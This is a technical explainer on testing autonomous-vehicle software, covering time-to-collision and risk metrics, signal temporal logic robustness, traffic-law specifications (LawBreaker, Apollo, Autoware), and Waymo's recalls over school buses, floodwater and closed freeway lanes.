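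At 1 second, the same brakes can prevent a collision at closing speeds of up to 14 m/s. The vehicles in this test started at 15 to 25 m/s, so their initial closing speeds were at most 10 m/s. With a threshold of 1 second, hard braking could therefore still prevent a crash in many of the runs that fail.

A higher threshold gives testers more failures to study and makes it easier to detect a difference between two versions of the software. But the extra failures help predict crashes only if near misses and crashes have similar causes. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that scores like time-to-collision may not reflect the risk of a collision, because they rely on assumptions about how vehicles will move.

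### Sun, rain and relative speed

The failures formed four clusters, which differed in weather and in how fast the vehicles were moving relative to one another:

| | Low relative speed | High relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | glancing collisions | violent collisions |
| Heavy rain | glancing collisions | violent collisions |

In one sunlit run, openpilot failed to detect the car ahead and drove into it. In one rainy run, it misidentified the lane boundaries. Under the traffic model, a typical failure in rain was about twice as likely as a typical failure in sunlight.

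The planning software was also partly to blame. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. Its best estimate of that position had also shifted too far forward. The planning software relied on the estimate without allowing enough for the uncertainty, and accelerated into the car. Testing either part separately would probably have missed this failure.

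All four clusters score zero or close to it, so $f$ does not separate the glancing collisions from the violent ones. Norden and colleagues could distinguish them only by going back to the conditions that produced each failure.

### Hazards that time-to-collision ranks badly

The table applies the openpilot rule to five invented runs.

| Run | Smallest time-to-collision | Result at 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
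| The car hits the one ahead at a relative speed of 2 m/s | 0 s | failure |
| The car hits the one ahead at a relative speed of 15 m/s | 0 s | failure |
| The car follows 3 m behind a lorry, both at a steady 30 m/s | infinite | safe |
| Another car cuts across and misses the bumper by 0.3 m, with both vehicles keeping a constant velocity | infinite | safe |
| The car drifts off the road in heavy rain with no other vehicle nearby | infinite | safe |

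The first two runs get the same score, although the second could kill someone. In the third, the car would be in serious danger if the lorry braked, but the score is calculated on the assumption that it won't.

The score is infinite in the fourth run because the predicted paths never quite meet. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) notes more generally that time-to-collision can't evaluate near-crashes because it presumes a collision will happen. One alternative is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. A car can't use the observed value as a warning, because it becomes known only after the danger has passed, but a tester can compute it from a recording of the whole run.

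The fifth run shows a gap in the openpilot test. The formula covers only the other five vehicles, so leaving the road doesn't count as unsafe unless it brings the car close to one of them. Openpilot misjudged lane boundaries in the rain, so the car may have left the road in some of the runs labelled safe.

Taking the smallest value in a run also ignores how long the danger lasted. If one car has a time-to-collision of 1.0 seconds for two seconds, and another reaches 0.9 for a tenth of a second, the smallest value makes the second run look worse. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes two alternatives. *Time-exposed* time-to-collision measures how long the value stays below a target, and *time-integrated* time-to-collision also counts how far below it falls. With a target of 1.5 seconds, the first run scores 2.0 and 1.0 on these measures and the second scores 0.1 and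 0.06, so both rank the first run as worse. The review found no single best way to combine the values from a run.

Norden and colleagues acknowledge the "inherent bias introduced by the single objective". They suggest using several metrics, or choosing $f$ at random from a set of them. A tester who uses several metrics must still decide how to combine them. Salah and colleagues keep four quantities separate: how many road users are exposed, how close a collision is, how severe it could be, and how long the danger lasts. They let whoever uses the result choose the weights.

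### Averages, quantiles and the worst cases

Once every run has a score, the tester must also choose how to summarise thousands of scores. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* that people often define risk as a failure probability, but can also define it as a summary of the whole distribution of costs.

Let $Z$ be the loss in one run, with larger values being worse. It could be the impact speed, with zero for a run without a crash. Three common summaries are:

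- *Expected loss*, $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, the average over all runs.
- *Value-at-risk*, the smallest loss that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \leq \alpha\}$$

- *Conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\tau(Z)\,d\tau$$

These are the definitions in *EVORA* (2023), a paper on off-road robots. With $\alpha = 1$, the last formula covers every run and equals the expected loss.

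The table compares three invented driving policies, with $\alpha$ set to 1%.

| Policy | Failure probability | Expected loss | Value-at-risk | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crashes in 1% of runs, at 2 m/s | 1% | 0.02 m/s | 0 m/s | 2 m/s |
| B: crashes in 1% of runs, at 15 m/s | 1% | 0.15 m/s | 0 m/s | 15 m/s |
| C: crashes in 0.1% of runs, at 30 m/s | 0.1% | 0.03 m/s | 0 m/s | 3 m/s |

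Policies A and B have the same failure probability, but the worst 1% of outcomes average 2 m/s for A and 15 m/s for B. Policy C fails a tenth as often as A, yet has a higher expected loss and a higher worst-1% average. A tester who reports only failure probabilities would rank C first and treat A and B as equal.

Value-at-risk is zero for all three because no more than 1% of their runs crash. With $\alpha$ at 0.9%, it rises to 2 m/s for A and 15 m/s for B, so a small change in $\alpha$ can matter as much as a small change in $\gamma$. Another weakness, which *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out, is that value-at-risk limits how often losses exceed it but doesn't show by how much.

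These results also depend on the choice of loss. If the loss were the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, B's worst-1% average would be about 56 times A's instead of 7.5 times. If the loss depended only on the smallest time-to-collision, every crash would score zero, so A and B would have the same worst-1% average, and no other summary of the scores could show which crashes were more severe.

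A tester can report several summaries and may not need extra simulations to do so. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) shows how to bound the expected cost, value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and failure probability from a finite set of simulated runs. Conditional value-at-risk still depends on rare events, so an estimate based on the worst 1% of 10,000 runs uses only 100 runs.

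### Autoware: a pass mark and a crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of summary to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving program. The paper's *Driver Licensing Test* covered 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. Each scenario had 33 to 84 test cases, each run three times. The program failed a case if any of the three runs included a collision, and it failed a scenario if it failed any case.

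Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios (43%), but the published counts add up to 499 passes in 723 cases (69%). The strict rule also counts two scenarios as failed even though its performance in them was very different. Autoware failed 7 of 46 cases when another car drifted out of its lane while traveling in the same direction, and all 51 when the other car came from the opposite direction.

Time-to-collision did not affect whether a scenario was passed. Liu and colleagues reported it only for passed scenarios, as the average of the minimum values from each case. When Autoware merged into a roundabout, the average over 40 cases was 1.92 seconds. The minimum may well have been below 1.5 seconds in some of those cases, but the average doesn't show how many.

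The *Driving Intelligence Test* estimated a crash rate from about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Liu and colleagues made dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common, then weighted the results to correct for this. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Liu and colleagues also sorted crashes into four severity levels by the difference in speed at impact. Policy A's crashes would fall in the lowest level, below 5 mph. B's and C's would both fall in the highest, above 15 mph, although C hits twice as fast as B.

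The crash rate excludes laps in which the simulator or Autoware behaved abnormally, for example when Autoware got stuck. Yet one of the most useful discoveries was a fault of this kind. Autoware planned a new route after another vehicle edged into its path at a small roundabout, and then stopped permanently. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Autoware also received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the test could not reveal vision failures like those openpilot had in sun and rain. Comparing Autoware's 330 miles with openpilot's 1,250 is misleading because the two tests differed in these inputs, in their roads and in their definitions of failure.

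### A threshold that selects which tests to repeat

Engineers can also use a threshold to decide which tests to run. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tried this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Their 224 simulated tests covered seven vehicle models in various driving scenarios, and the full set took about 59 hours to run. A test failed if the gap to the car ahead fell below 20 m or the car strayed more than 1 m from the centre of its lane.

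Before a software update, the researchers measured each vehicle's margin, or how close it came to failing. If the vehicles' margins in a scenario differed by no more than a threshold $\theta$, they repeated only the test with the smallest margin after the update and assumed that the others would give the same result. On a simulated stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by 0.94. This was below the threshold of $\theta = 5$, so only the pickup truck, which had the smallest margin, had to repeat the test.

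The highest values of $\theta$ left one vehicle per scenario and saved 26% to 30% of the testing time. The table shows how many failures these settings missed. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Software update | Tests that fail | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 | 7 (15%) |
| Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 | 1 (4%) |
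| Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 | 6 (18%) |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| Lane keeping receives a weaker signal about bends ahead | 7 | 0 |

The choice of $\theta$ affects which failures the tester sees but, unlike $\gamma$, not which runs count as failures. For the two cruise-control updates, values of $\theta$ below 5 saved time without missing any failures. The method works poorly when an update affects the vehicles differently from one another, because a vehicle with a comfortable margin before the update may fail after it. Such failures were most common when lane keeping planned fewer steps ahead.

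The second update set the car's following distance to 10 m, while the safety specification still required 20 m. If the engineers intended the shorter gap, some of the 23 failures may show only that nobody had updated the specification. Changing $\theta$ would not reveal whether this is the case.

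## Requirements over time: an automatic transmission and traffic law

Many safety requirements concern the order and timing of events, such as "after the light turns red, the car must stop within three seconds". Like the stop-line rule at the crosswalk, this requirement can't be checked from the current state alone, because the car's speed and the light's colour don't show how long ago the light turned red.

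Adding a clock to the simulation state solves the problem, but each new rule then needs its own code. In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan warn that such code can be hard to interpret and maintain, and that programmers make mistakes in it. Many testers therefore write their rules in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language that researchers first proposed for electronic circuits.

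### Writing a requirement as a formula

The smallest STL formula is an *atomic condition*, which compares a measured quantity with a constant, such as speed < 120. The words "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) combine conditions, and three operators add time:

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| always | $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now |
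| eventually | $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now |
| until | $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now, and $\varphi_1$ holds until then |

An operator without an interval covers the rest of the run. With speed in km/h, and anything below 0.5 counting as stopped, the red-light rule becomes

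$$\Box\,\big(\text{red} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\,(\text{speed} < 0.5)\big)$$

At every moment when the light is red, the car must come to a stop within the next three seconds. This formula also catches a car that stops and then drives off while the light is still red. But it wrongly flags a car that slows down for a red light and rolls through just after it turns green, because the car never stopped. Replacing the last condition with "speed < 0.5 or the light is green" fixes this.

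The "until" operator can cause a similar mistake. The formula (speed < 0.5) $\mathcal{U}_{[0,10]}$ (crosswalk clear) seems to require only that the car wait for pedestrians. If someone takes 12 seconds to cross, the formula is false even though the car waited, because the formula also requires the crosswalk to clear within 10 seconds.

The near-miss rule for aircraft needs only "always". Corso and colleagues, in their survey of safety validation, write it as

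$$\Box\,\neg(h < 500 \wedge v < 100)$$

where $h$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet.

### Robustness: by how much a run passes or fails

*Robustness* turns a yes-or-no formula into a number that can guide a search. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the standard definition, which builds up the number from the smallest parts of the formula. If $\rho(\varphi, t)$ is the robustness of $\varphi$ at time $t$, then

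$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(x < c,\ t) &= c - x(t) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\ t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t)\} \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\ t) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi_1, t),\ \rho(\varphi_2, t)\} \\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')
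\end{aligned}
$$

"And" and "always" fail if any part fails, so they take the minimum. "Or" and "eventually" hold if any part holds, so they take the maximum.

Suppose the requirement is that speed always stays below 120 km/h for 30 seconds, and a simulator records the speed every five seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 0 | 40 | 75 | 98 | 112 | 117 | 109 |
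| Margin, 120 − speed | 120 | 80 | 45 | 22 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The smallest margin is 3, so the run passes with a robustness of 3. If the speed had peaked at 126, the robustness would have been −6.

For the aircraft rule, robustness is the smallest value of $\max(h - 500,\ v - 100)$ during the encounter. A pass at 510 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically scores 10, and so does a pass at 0 feet horizontally and 110 feet vertically, although the penalty based on straight-line miss distance was very different for the two.

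This kind of robustness measures the size of a margin but not timing. Under the red-light rule, a car that stops one second after the light changes gets the same score as one that stops after 2.9 seconds, because both reach a speed of zero before the deadline. The score therefore gives the search no information that the second car was nearly too late. Zhang and colleagues mention other versions of robustness that measure how long before its deadline an event occurs.

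### Three requirements for an automatic transmission

One of the most widely used test problems for these methods is a model of a car with a four-speed automatic transmission. The tester controls the throttle and the brake, and the model calculates the speed $v$, the engine revolutions per minute $\omega$ and the gear. The model is part of the yearly falsification contest that Khandait and colleagues report. Three of its requirements are:

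- **AT1:** $\Box_{[0,20]}\,(v < 120)$. Speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds.
- **AT2:** $\Box_{[0,10]}\,(\omega < 4750)$. Revolutions stay below 4,750 for the first 10 seconds.
- **AT6a:** $(\Box_{[0,30]}\,\omega < 3000) \rightarrow (\Box_{[0,4]}\,v < 35)$. If revolutions stay below 3,000 for 30 seconds, speed stays below 35 for the first four.

The table shows results from 2026 for random search and three of the competing tools. Throttle and brake could change only every five seconds. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial, except CRLFal, which had 100. The number in brackets is the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

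| Search method | AT1 | AT2 | AT6a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (19) | 10 of 10 (157) |
| ForeSee | 8 of 10 (473) | 7 of 10 (52) | 10 of 10 (108) |
| CRLFal | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (21) | 10 of 10 (34) |
| GLLMPro | 10 of 10 (1) | 10 of 10 (1) | 10 of 10 (31) |

AT1 is hard for random search because very few inputs violate it. Another tool, Part-X, estimated that they make up less than 0.06% of all inputs, compared with 12% to 28% for AT2. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step according to how much it contributed to a violation. GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to propose inputs based on the requirement, the signal names and the scores of earlier tests. GPT-5's first proposal violated AT1 in all ten trials. The proposal was presumably full throttle with no braking, an obvious choice given what a throttle does.

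ATheNA had similar help from a hand-written preference for high throttle and low braking, but found no violation of AT1 in any trial.

The difficulty of breaking a requirement doesn't indicate how serious a violation would be. Breaking AT1 shows only that the car can reach 120 within 20 seconds, which is not a defect in a transmission. The difficulty depends heavily on the constants in the formula, and Zhang and colleagues made harder versions of similar requirements by changing a single constant. The contest uses these formulas to compare search tools, so its results provide little information about whether the car is safe.

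The organisers also found that FalCAuN can report a failure when the full recording satisfies the requirement. It checks signals only at separate points in time, so it can miss a condition that holds briefly between two of those points and report that an "eventually" requirement failed.

### When revolutions hide speed

AT6a combines two quantities with very different sizes. "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness of AT6a is the larger of two numbers: the highest revolutions minus 3,000, and 35 minus the highest speed in the first four seconds. Here are five invented runs:

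| Highest revolutions | Highest speed in first 4 s | Revolutions part | Speed part | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 30 | 600 | 5 | 600 |
| 3,600 | 40 | 600 | −5 | 600 |
| 3,100 | 30 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 2,900 | 30 | −100 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,900 | 36 | −100 | −1 | −1 (violation) |

The first two runs get the same score, although only the second breaks the speed limit. As long as the revolutions are well above 3,000, the score doesn't reflect whether a change to the throttle brings the speed closer to 35. Researchers call this the *scale problem*. It also makes the search depend on the choice of units. If the simulator recorded revolutions per hour, the limit would be 180,000 and the speed would affect the score even less often, although the same runs would fail.

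To measure the effect of units, Zhang and colleagues used a requirement that speed stay below a limit *and* revolutions stay below 4,780. They multiplied both the speed and its limit by a constant, which doesn't change whether a run violates the requirement, and ran the falsification tool Breach and their own method. The table gives the average number of successes in 30 trials.

| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Zhang and colleagues' method |
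|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", the smaller margin sets the score, so shrinking the speed values makes Breach concentrate on the speed limit. Enlarging them makes Breach concentrate on the engine revolutions, and it then almost never finds a violation, which suggests that the limit of 4,780 is much harder to break. A tester who used the wrong units could easily have concluded that the car met the requirement.

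One of three common remedies is *normalising*, which divides each margin by a typical size. If we divide the two parts of AT6a by 3,000 and 35, the third run in the table of invented runs has a revolutions part of 0.03 and a speed part of 0.14, so its score now reflects the speed. The first two runs still score 0.2 each, because the score is the maximum of the two parts and ignores the smaller one. Corso and colleagues add that a tester may not know the range of each quantity in advance.

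*Smoothing* replaces the maximum with a formula in which both numbers count. One version is

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(e^{k\rho_1} + e^{k\rho_2}\right)$$

With $k = 10$ and the normalised margins, the first run scores 0.245 and the second 0.203, so the search can treat the second as closer to a violation. Without normalising, the difference between 600 and 5 is so large that smoothing has no visible effect. A smoothed score also does not match the specification exactly. If both margins are −0.01, the run is a violation, but its smoothed score is about +0.06, so the tester has to check the final verdict with the original formula.

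Zhang and colleagues instead choose one condition at a time. Their program treats the two conditions like two slot machines and learns which one pays out more often. The reward is the share of the original margin that the search has removed so far. Cutting a speed margin from 40 to 10 gives 0.75, and cutting a revolutions margin from 2,000 to 1,000 gives 0.5, so the units cancel out. For an "or", a run must break both conditions at the same moment, so the program scores the chosen condition only at moments when the run already breaks the other one. ForeSee extends the idea to formulas with many parts. It broke AT6a with about a third fewer simulations than random search, but did worse than random search on AT2, which has only one quantity and therefore no scale problem.

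### Chinese traffic law as a specification

A self-driving car that runs every red light without hitting anyone passes a test that counts only collisions. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) takes a stricter standard from China's road traffic regulations. It extends STL with variables that describe the road from the driver's point of view, such as the colour of the traffic light ahead or whether a vehicle with priority is ahead. One formula can then apply at any junction without specifying the position or number of a particular light.

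They found 60 rules that applied to a self-driving car, counting the parts of an article separately. They could write 57 as formulas but test only 24. Most of the others needed something the simulator's maps lacked, such as railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows. A rule about keeping the doors closed was untestable because the driving software had no door sensor. None of the 12 highway rules could be tested.

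The tests used versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo received the true positions of other road users, so the tests did not cover its vision. LawBreaker first lists the ways to break each formula. For example, "If A or B, then C" can fail because A is true without C or because B is true without C. The 24 rules gave 82 such ways. LawBreaker then changes the traffic, weather and time of day to try to find as many of them as possible. It uses robustness with the opposite sign, so a car that reaches 85 km/h under a limit of 80 scores +5.

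In each run of 420 tests, the search found 16 to 25 of the 82 ways on average, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo. That was one to five more than random testing found. The results for Apollo were:

| | Apollo 5.0 | Apollo 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules violated, out of 24 | 12 | 14 |
| Tests with a violation and an accident | 77 | 96 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the newer version's worse record to its deep-learning model, which drove more aggressively. The 173 accidents came from roughly 10,000 tests, so a tester who looked only for crashes would have missed most of what LawBreaker found. Some violations don't necessarily end in a collision. In one case, Apollo reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In another, it drove fast in heavy rain or fog.

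Some violations were merely inefficient. Apollo sometimes stayed still at a green light or waited behind a stationary vehicle instead of overtaking it. Both break the same article of the traffic law as running a red light.

### What changed in translation

The law does not actually require a car to move at a green light. It says that vehicles are allowed to pass. Sun and colleagues turned this permission into a duty, and they had to make similar decisions elsewhere:

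| What the regulation says | What the formula requires |
|---|---|
| On green, vehicles may pass | If nobody with priority is ahead, a car at the junction must exceed 0.5 km/h within two time steps |
| On red, vehicles turning right may pass if they hinder nobody | A car turning right must move within two time steps if nobody with priority is ahead |
| On yellow, vehicles that have crossed the stop line may continue | A car at or past the line must move within two time steps. A car less than 3.5 m before the line must stop within three |
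| At a junction without lights, signs or markings, stop and look, and let traffic from the right go first | The car must stand still until no vehicle with priority is ahead |

Under these formulas, a cautious car that waits for green before turning right breaks the law. The yellow-light formula can also require a stop that the car can't make. A car travelling at 11.1 m/s needs about 9 m to stop, even with hard braking. If the light turns yellow when the car is 3 m from the line, it can't stop before the line, and stopping in the junction would be worse than driving on.

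The last formula is too lenient. If no vehicle with priority is ahead, the "until" condition is already true, so the car doesn't have to stop and look as the regulation requires. Apollo never violated this formula, but that doesn't show that it would have obeyed the regulation.

Sun and colleagues left out three rules as too vague, including one that tells drivers to obey ferry staff and one about priority on mountain roads. A speed limit is easy to formalise because the law gives the number, but an instruction such as "when safe to do so" leaves the judgement to the driver.

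The closest example among the rules they did formalise is Article 42, which tells drivers at a flashing yellow light to "pass after confirming safety". A formula can require a low speed or a clear junction, but it can't check whether the driver confirmed safety, so a car that never looks will satisfy such a formula whenever the junction is empty. Sun and colleagues chose one interpretation and noted that users could add a condition about pedestrians.

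Some of the judgement about what is unsafe is also in the definitions of the variables. A pedestrian on a crosswalk counts as "ahead" only within five metres of the car, which is less than the stopping distance at 11.1 m/s. Someone who reads only the formula will see that the car must give way to pedestrians ahead, but may not know that this excludes a pedestrian six metres away.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in the same language

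Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is easier to translate than traffic law because its authors had already written it as mathematics. Sun and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, who generated tests by monitoring the RSS rules. The duty to brake, for example, can take the form

$$\Box\,\big(\Box_{[0,\rho]}\,D \rightarrow \Diamond_{[\rho,\rho]}\,(\text{braking} \geq b)\big)$$

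where $D$ means that the situation is dangerous and the gap along the road became unsafe last, and $\rho$ is now the response time. If $D$ lasts for the whole response time, the car must be braking at $b$ or harder at the end of it. The robustness of this formula would show by how much the braking fell short, which the share of time spent driving improperly does not. However, the formula mixes gaps in metres with braking in m/s², so it has a scale problem of its own.

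### Counting each kind of violation separately

In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) count collisions, red-light violations, stop-sign violations and speeding separately. If the four rules were joined with "and" into one formula, a search might stop at a minor speeding violation and never reach a crash. The paper uses short programs instead of STL formulas. One checks whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap, and the others compare each car's recorded movements with the lights, stop signs and speed limits.

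In these tests, the software under test drives every vehicle, so no collision can be blamed on a scripted driver. Two copies of the software can collide because each reacts to the other, even if either one would have avoided a vehicle that followed a fixed script.

Their tool, EVITA, searches for traffic with few vehicles in which the cars often change their plans in response to one another, in as many different ways as possible. An earlier tool, DoppelTest, instead searches directly for violations. Cavaleri and colleagues used both to test Apollo on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs.

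| | EVITA | DoppelTest |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Different kinds of collision | 14 | 4 |

The kinds of collision differ in the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle. EVITA also found more red-light and speeding violations, and slightly more stop-sign violations. Both tools applied the same definitions of a violation, so the difference came from how they searched. However, EVITA does not simulate pedestrians, so it can't find cases where a car fails to give way to one.

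## Robotaxis on public roads: hazards that crash measures leave out

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But in 2025 and 2026 its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed freeway lanes. Federal regulators complained that driverless cars were obstructing emergency crews. Hardly any of these events involved a collision, so crash statistics mostly leave them out, and a simulation test that counted only collisions would have labelled nearly all of them safe.

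### The crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. The data in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) cover 2021 to 2024 and include 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

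Teoh and colleagues first had to define a crash. Until 2025, companies testing self-driving cars had to report even incidents such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, but human drivers report only about half of their crashes. The researchers read the description of each incident and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes from all these companies met that standard.

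In its own analysis of 271 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

Neither analysis could have shown many of the incidents described below. The IIHS data end before the first of them. Waymo's data include the school bus incidents, but nobody was hurt in them, so those trips count as ordinary safe miles. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that Waymo also filtered the human data to match the surface streets where its cars mostly drive. The comparison may therefore exclude driving on closed freeways.

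### Three reasons a test can miss a hazard

Simulation testing before release could have missed these hazards for any of three reasons:

- *Missing rule*: the simulator can produce the event, but the specification labels it safe.
- *Inadequate simulator*: no test can produce the event, because the simulator lacks something such as a stop arm or standing water.
- *Untested case*: the rule and the simulator would both have caught the event, but nobody tried that combination of circumstances.

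A company can find out why its simulation testing missed a hazardous event by trying to recreate the event in the simulator it was using at the time. If it can't, the simulator was inadequate. If it can and the run counts as safe under the specification, a rule was missing. If the run counts as unsafe, nobody had tested the case.

Outsiders can't do this and have to rely mostly on recall reports, which describe how the cars behaved on the road. None of the three Waymo recall reports cited below mentions simulation. Recall reports sometimes reveal a rule in the driving software, but that doesn't prove the testers applied the same rule. For example, programmers can write software to stop for school buses while testers check only for collisions.

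### School buses

When a company recalls a robotaxi, it files a defect report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The recall is usually a software update.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of incidents involving school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the same fault and knew of no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

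The fault came from a conflict between two behaviours that Waymo had designed. Its cars were supposed to wait for a school bus with flashing red lights, but also to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which included school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

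The driving software evidently had a rule about stopping for buses. The recall report doesn't specify whether Waymo's test specification had the same rule or counted only collisions. If it had the rule, this was probably an untested case. If it counted only collisions, every one of these runs would have passed. Because the fault appeared with one release, a side-by-side comparison of the old and new software, like the differential tests of aircraft collision avoidance, could have exposed it, but only if the comparison checked a rule about buses.

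Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. By then Waymo had good reason to test whether its cars passed school buses illegally, so a missing rule probably doesn't explain the later violations. The tests may have left out some kinds of encounter with school buses, or the simulator may have represented them badly.

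### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, but it only slowed and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says this can cause a loss of control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary measure, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

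The software had detected the water, so the mistake was in what the car did next. This suggests that a rule was missing or too weak, and that slowing down counted as an adequate response. But the report gives no cause, and other explanations are possible. If a simulator models a wet road only as slippery, a simulated car can drive through a metre of water without damage. Waymo may also have wanted to avoid sudden stops on faster roads, where another car could hit its car from behind.

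### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports that one of its engineering directors named construction and police activity at the time as things that can be different on freeways. The company had therefore identified the hazard, at least in general terms, before the first of these events:

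| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software, and freeway rides began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more, three days after Waymo had restricted freeway driving to reduce the risk |

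NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) cover the later ones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 autumn incidents.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two incidents. Three cars entered a construction zone, and later a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled about 4,500 vehicles. California's ban will last until the company demonstrates an effective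 fix.

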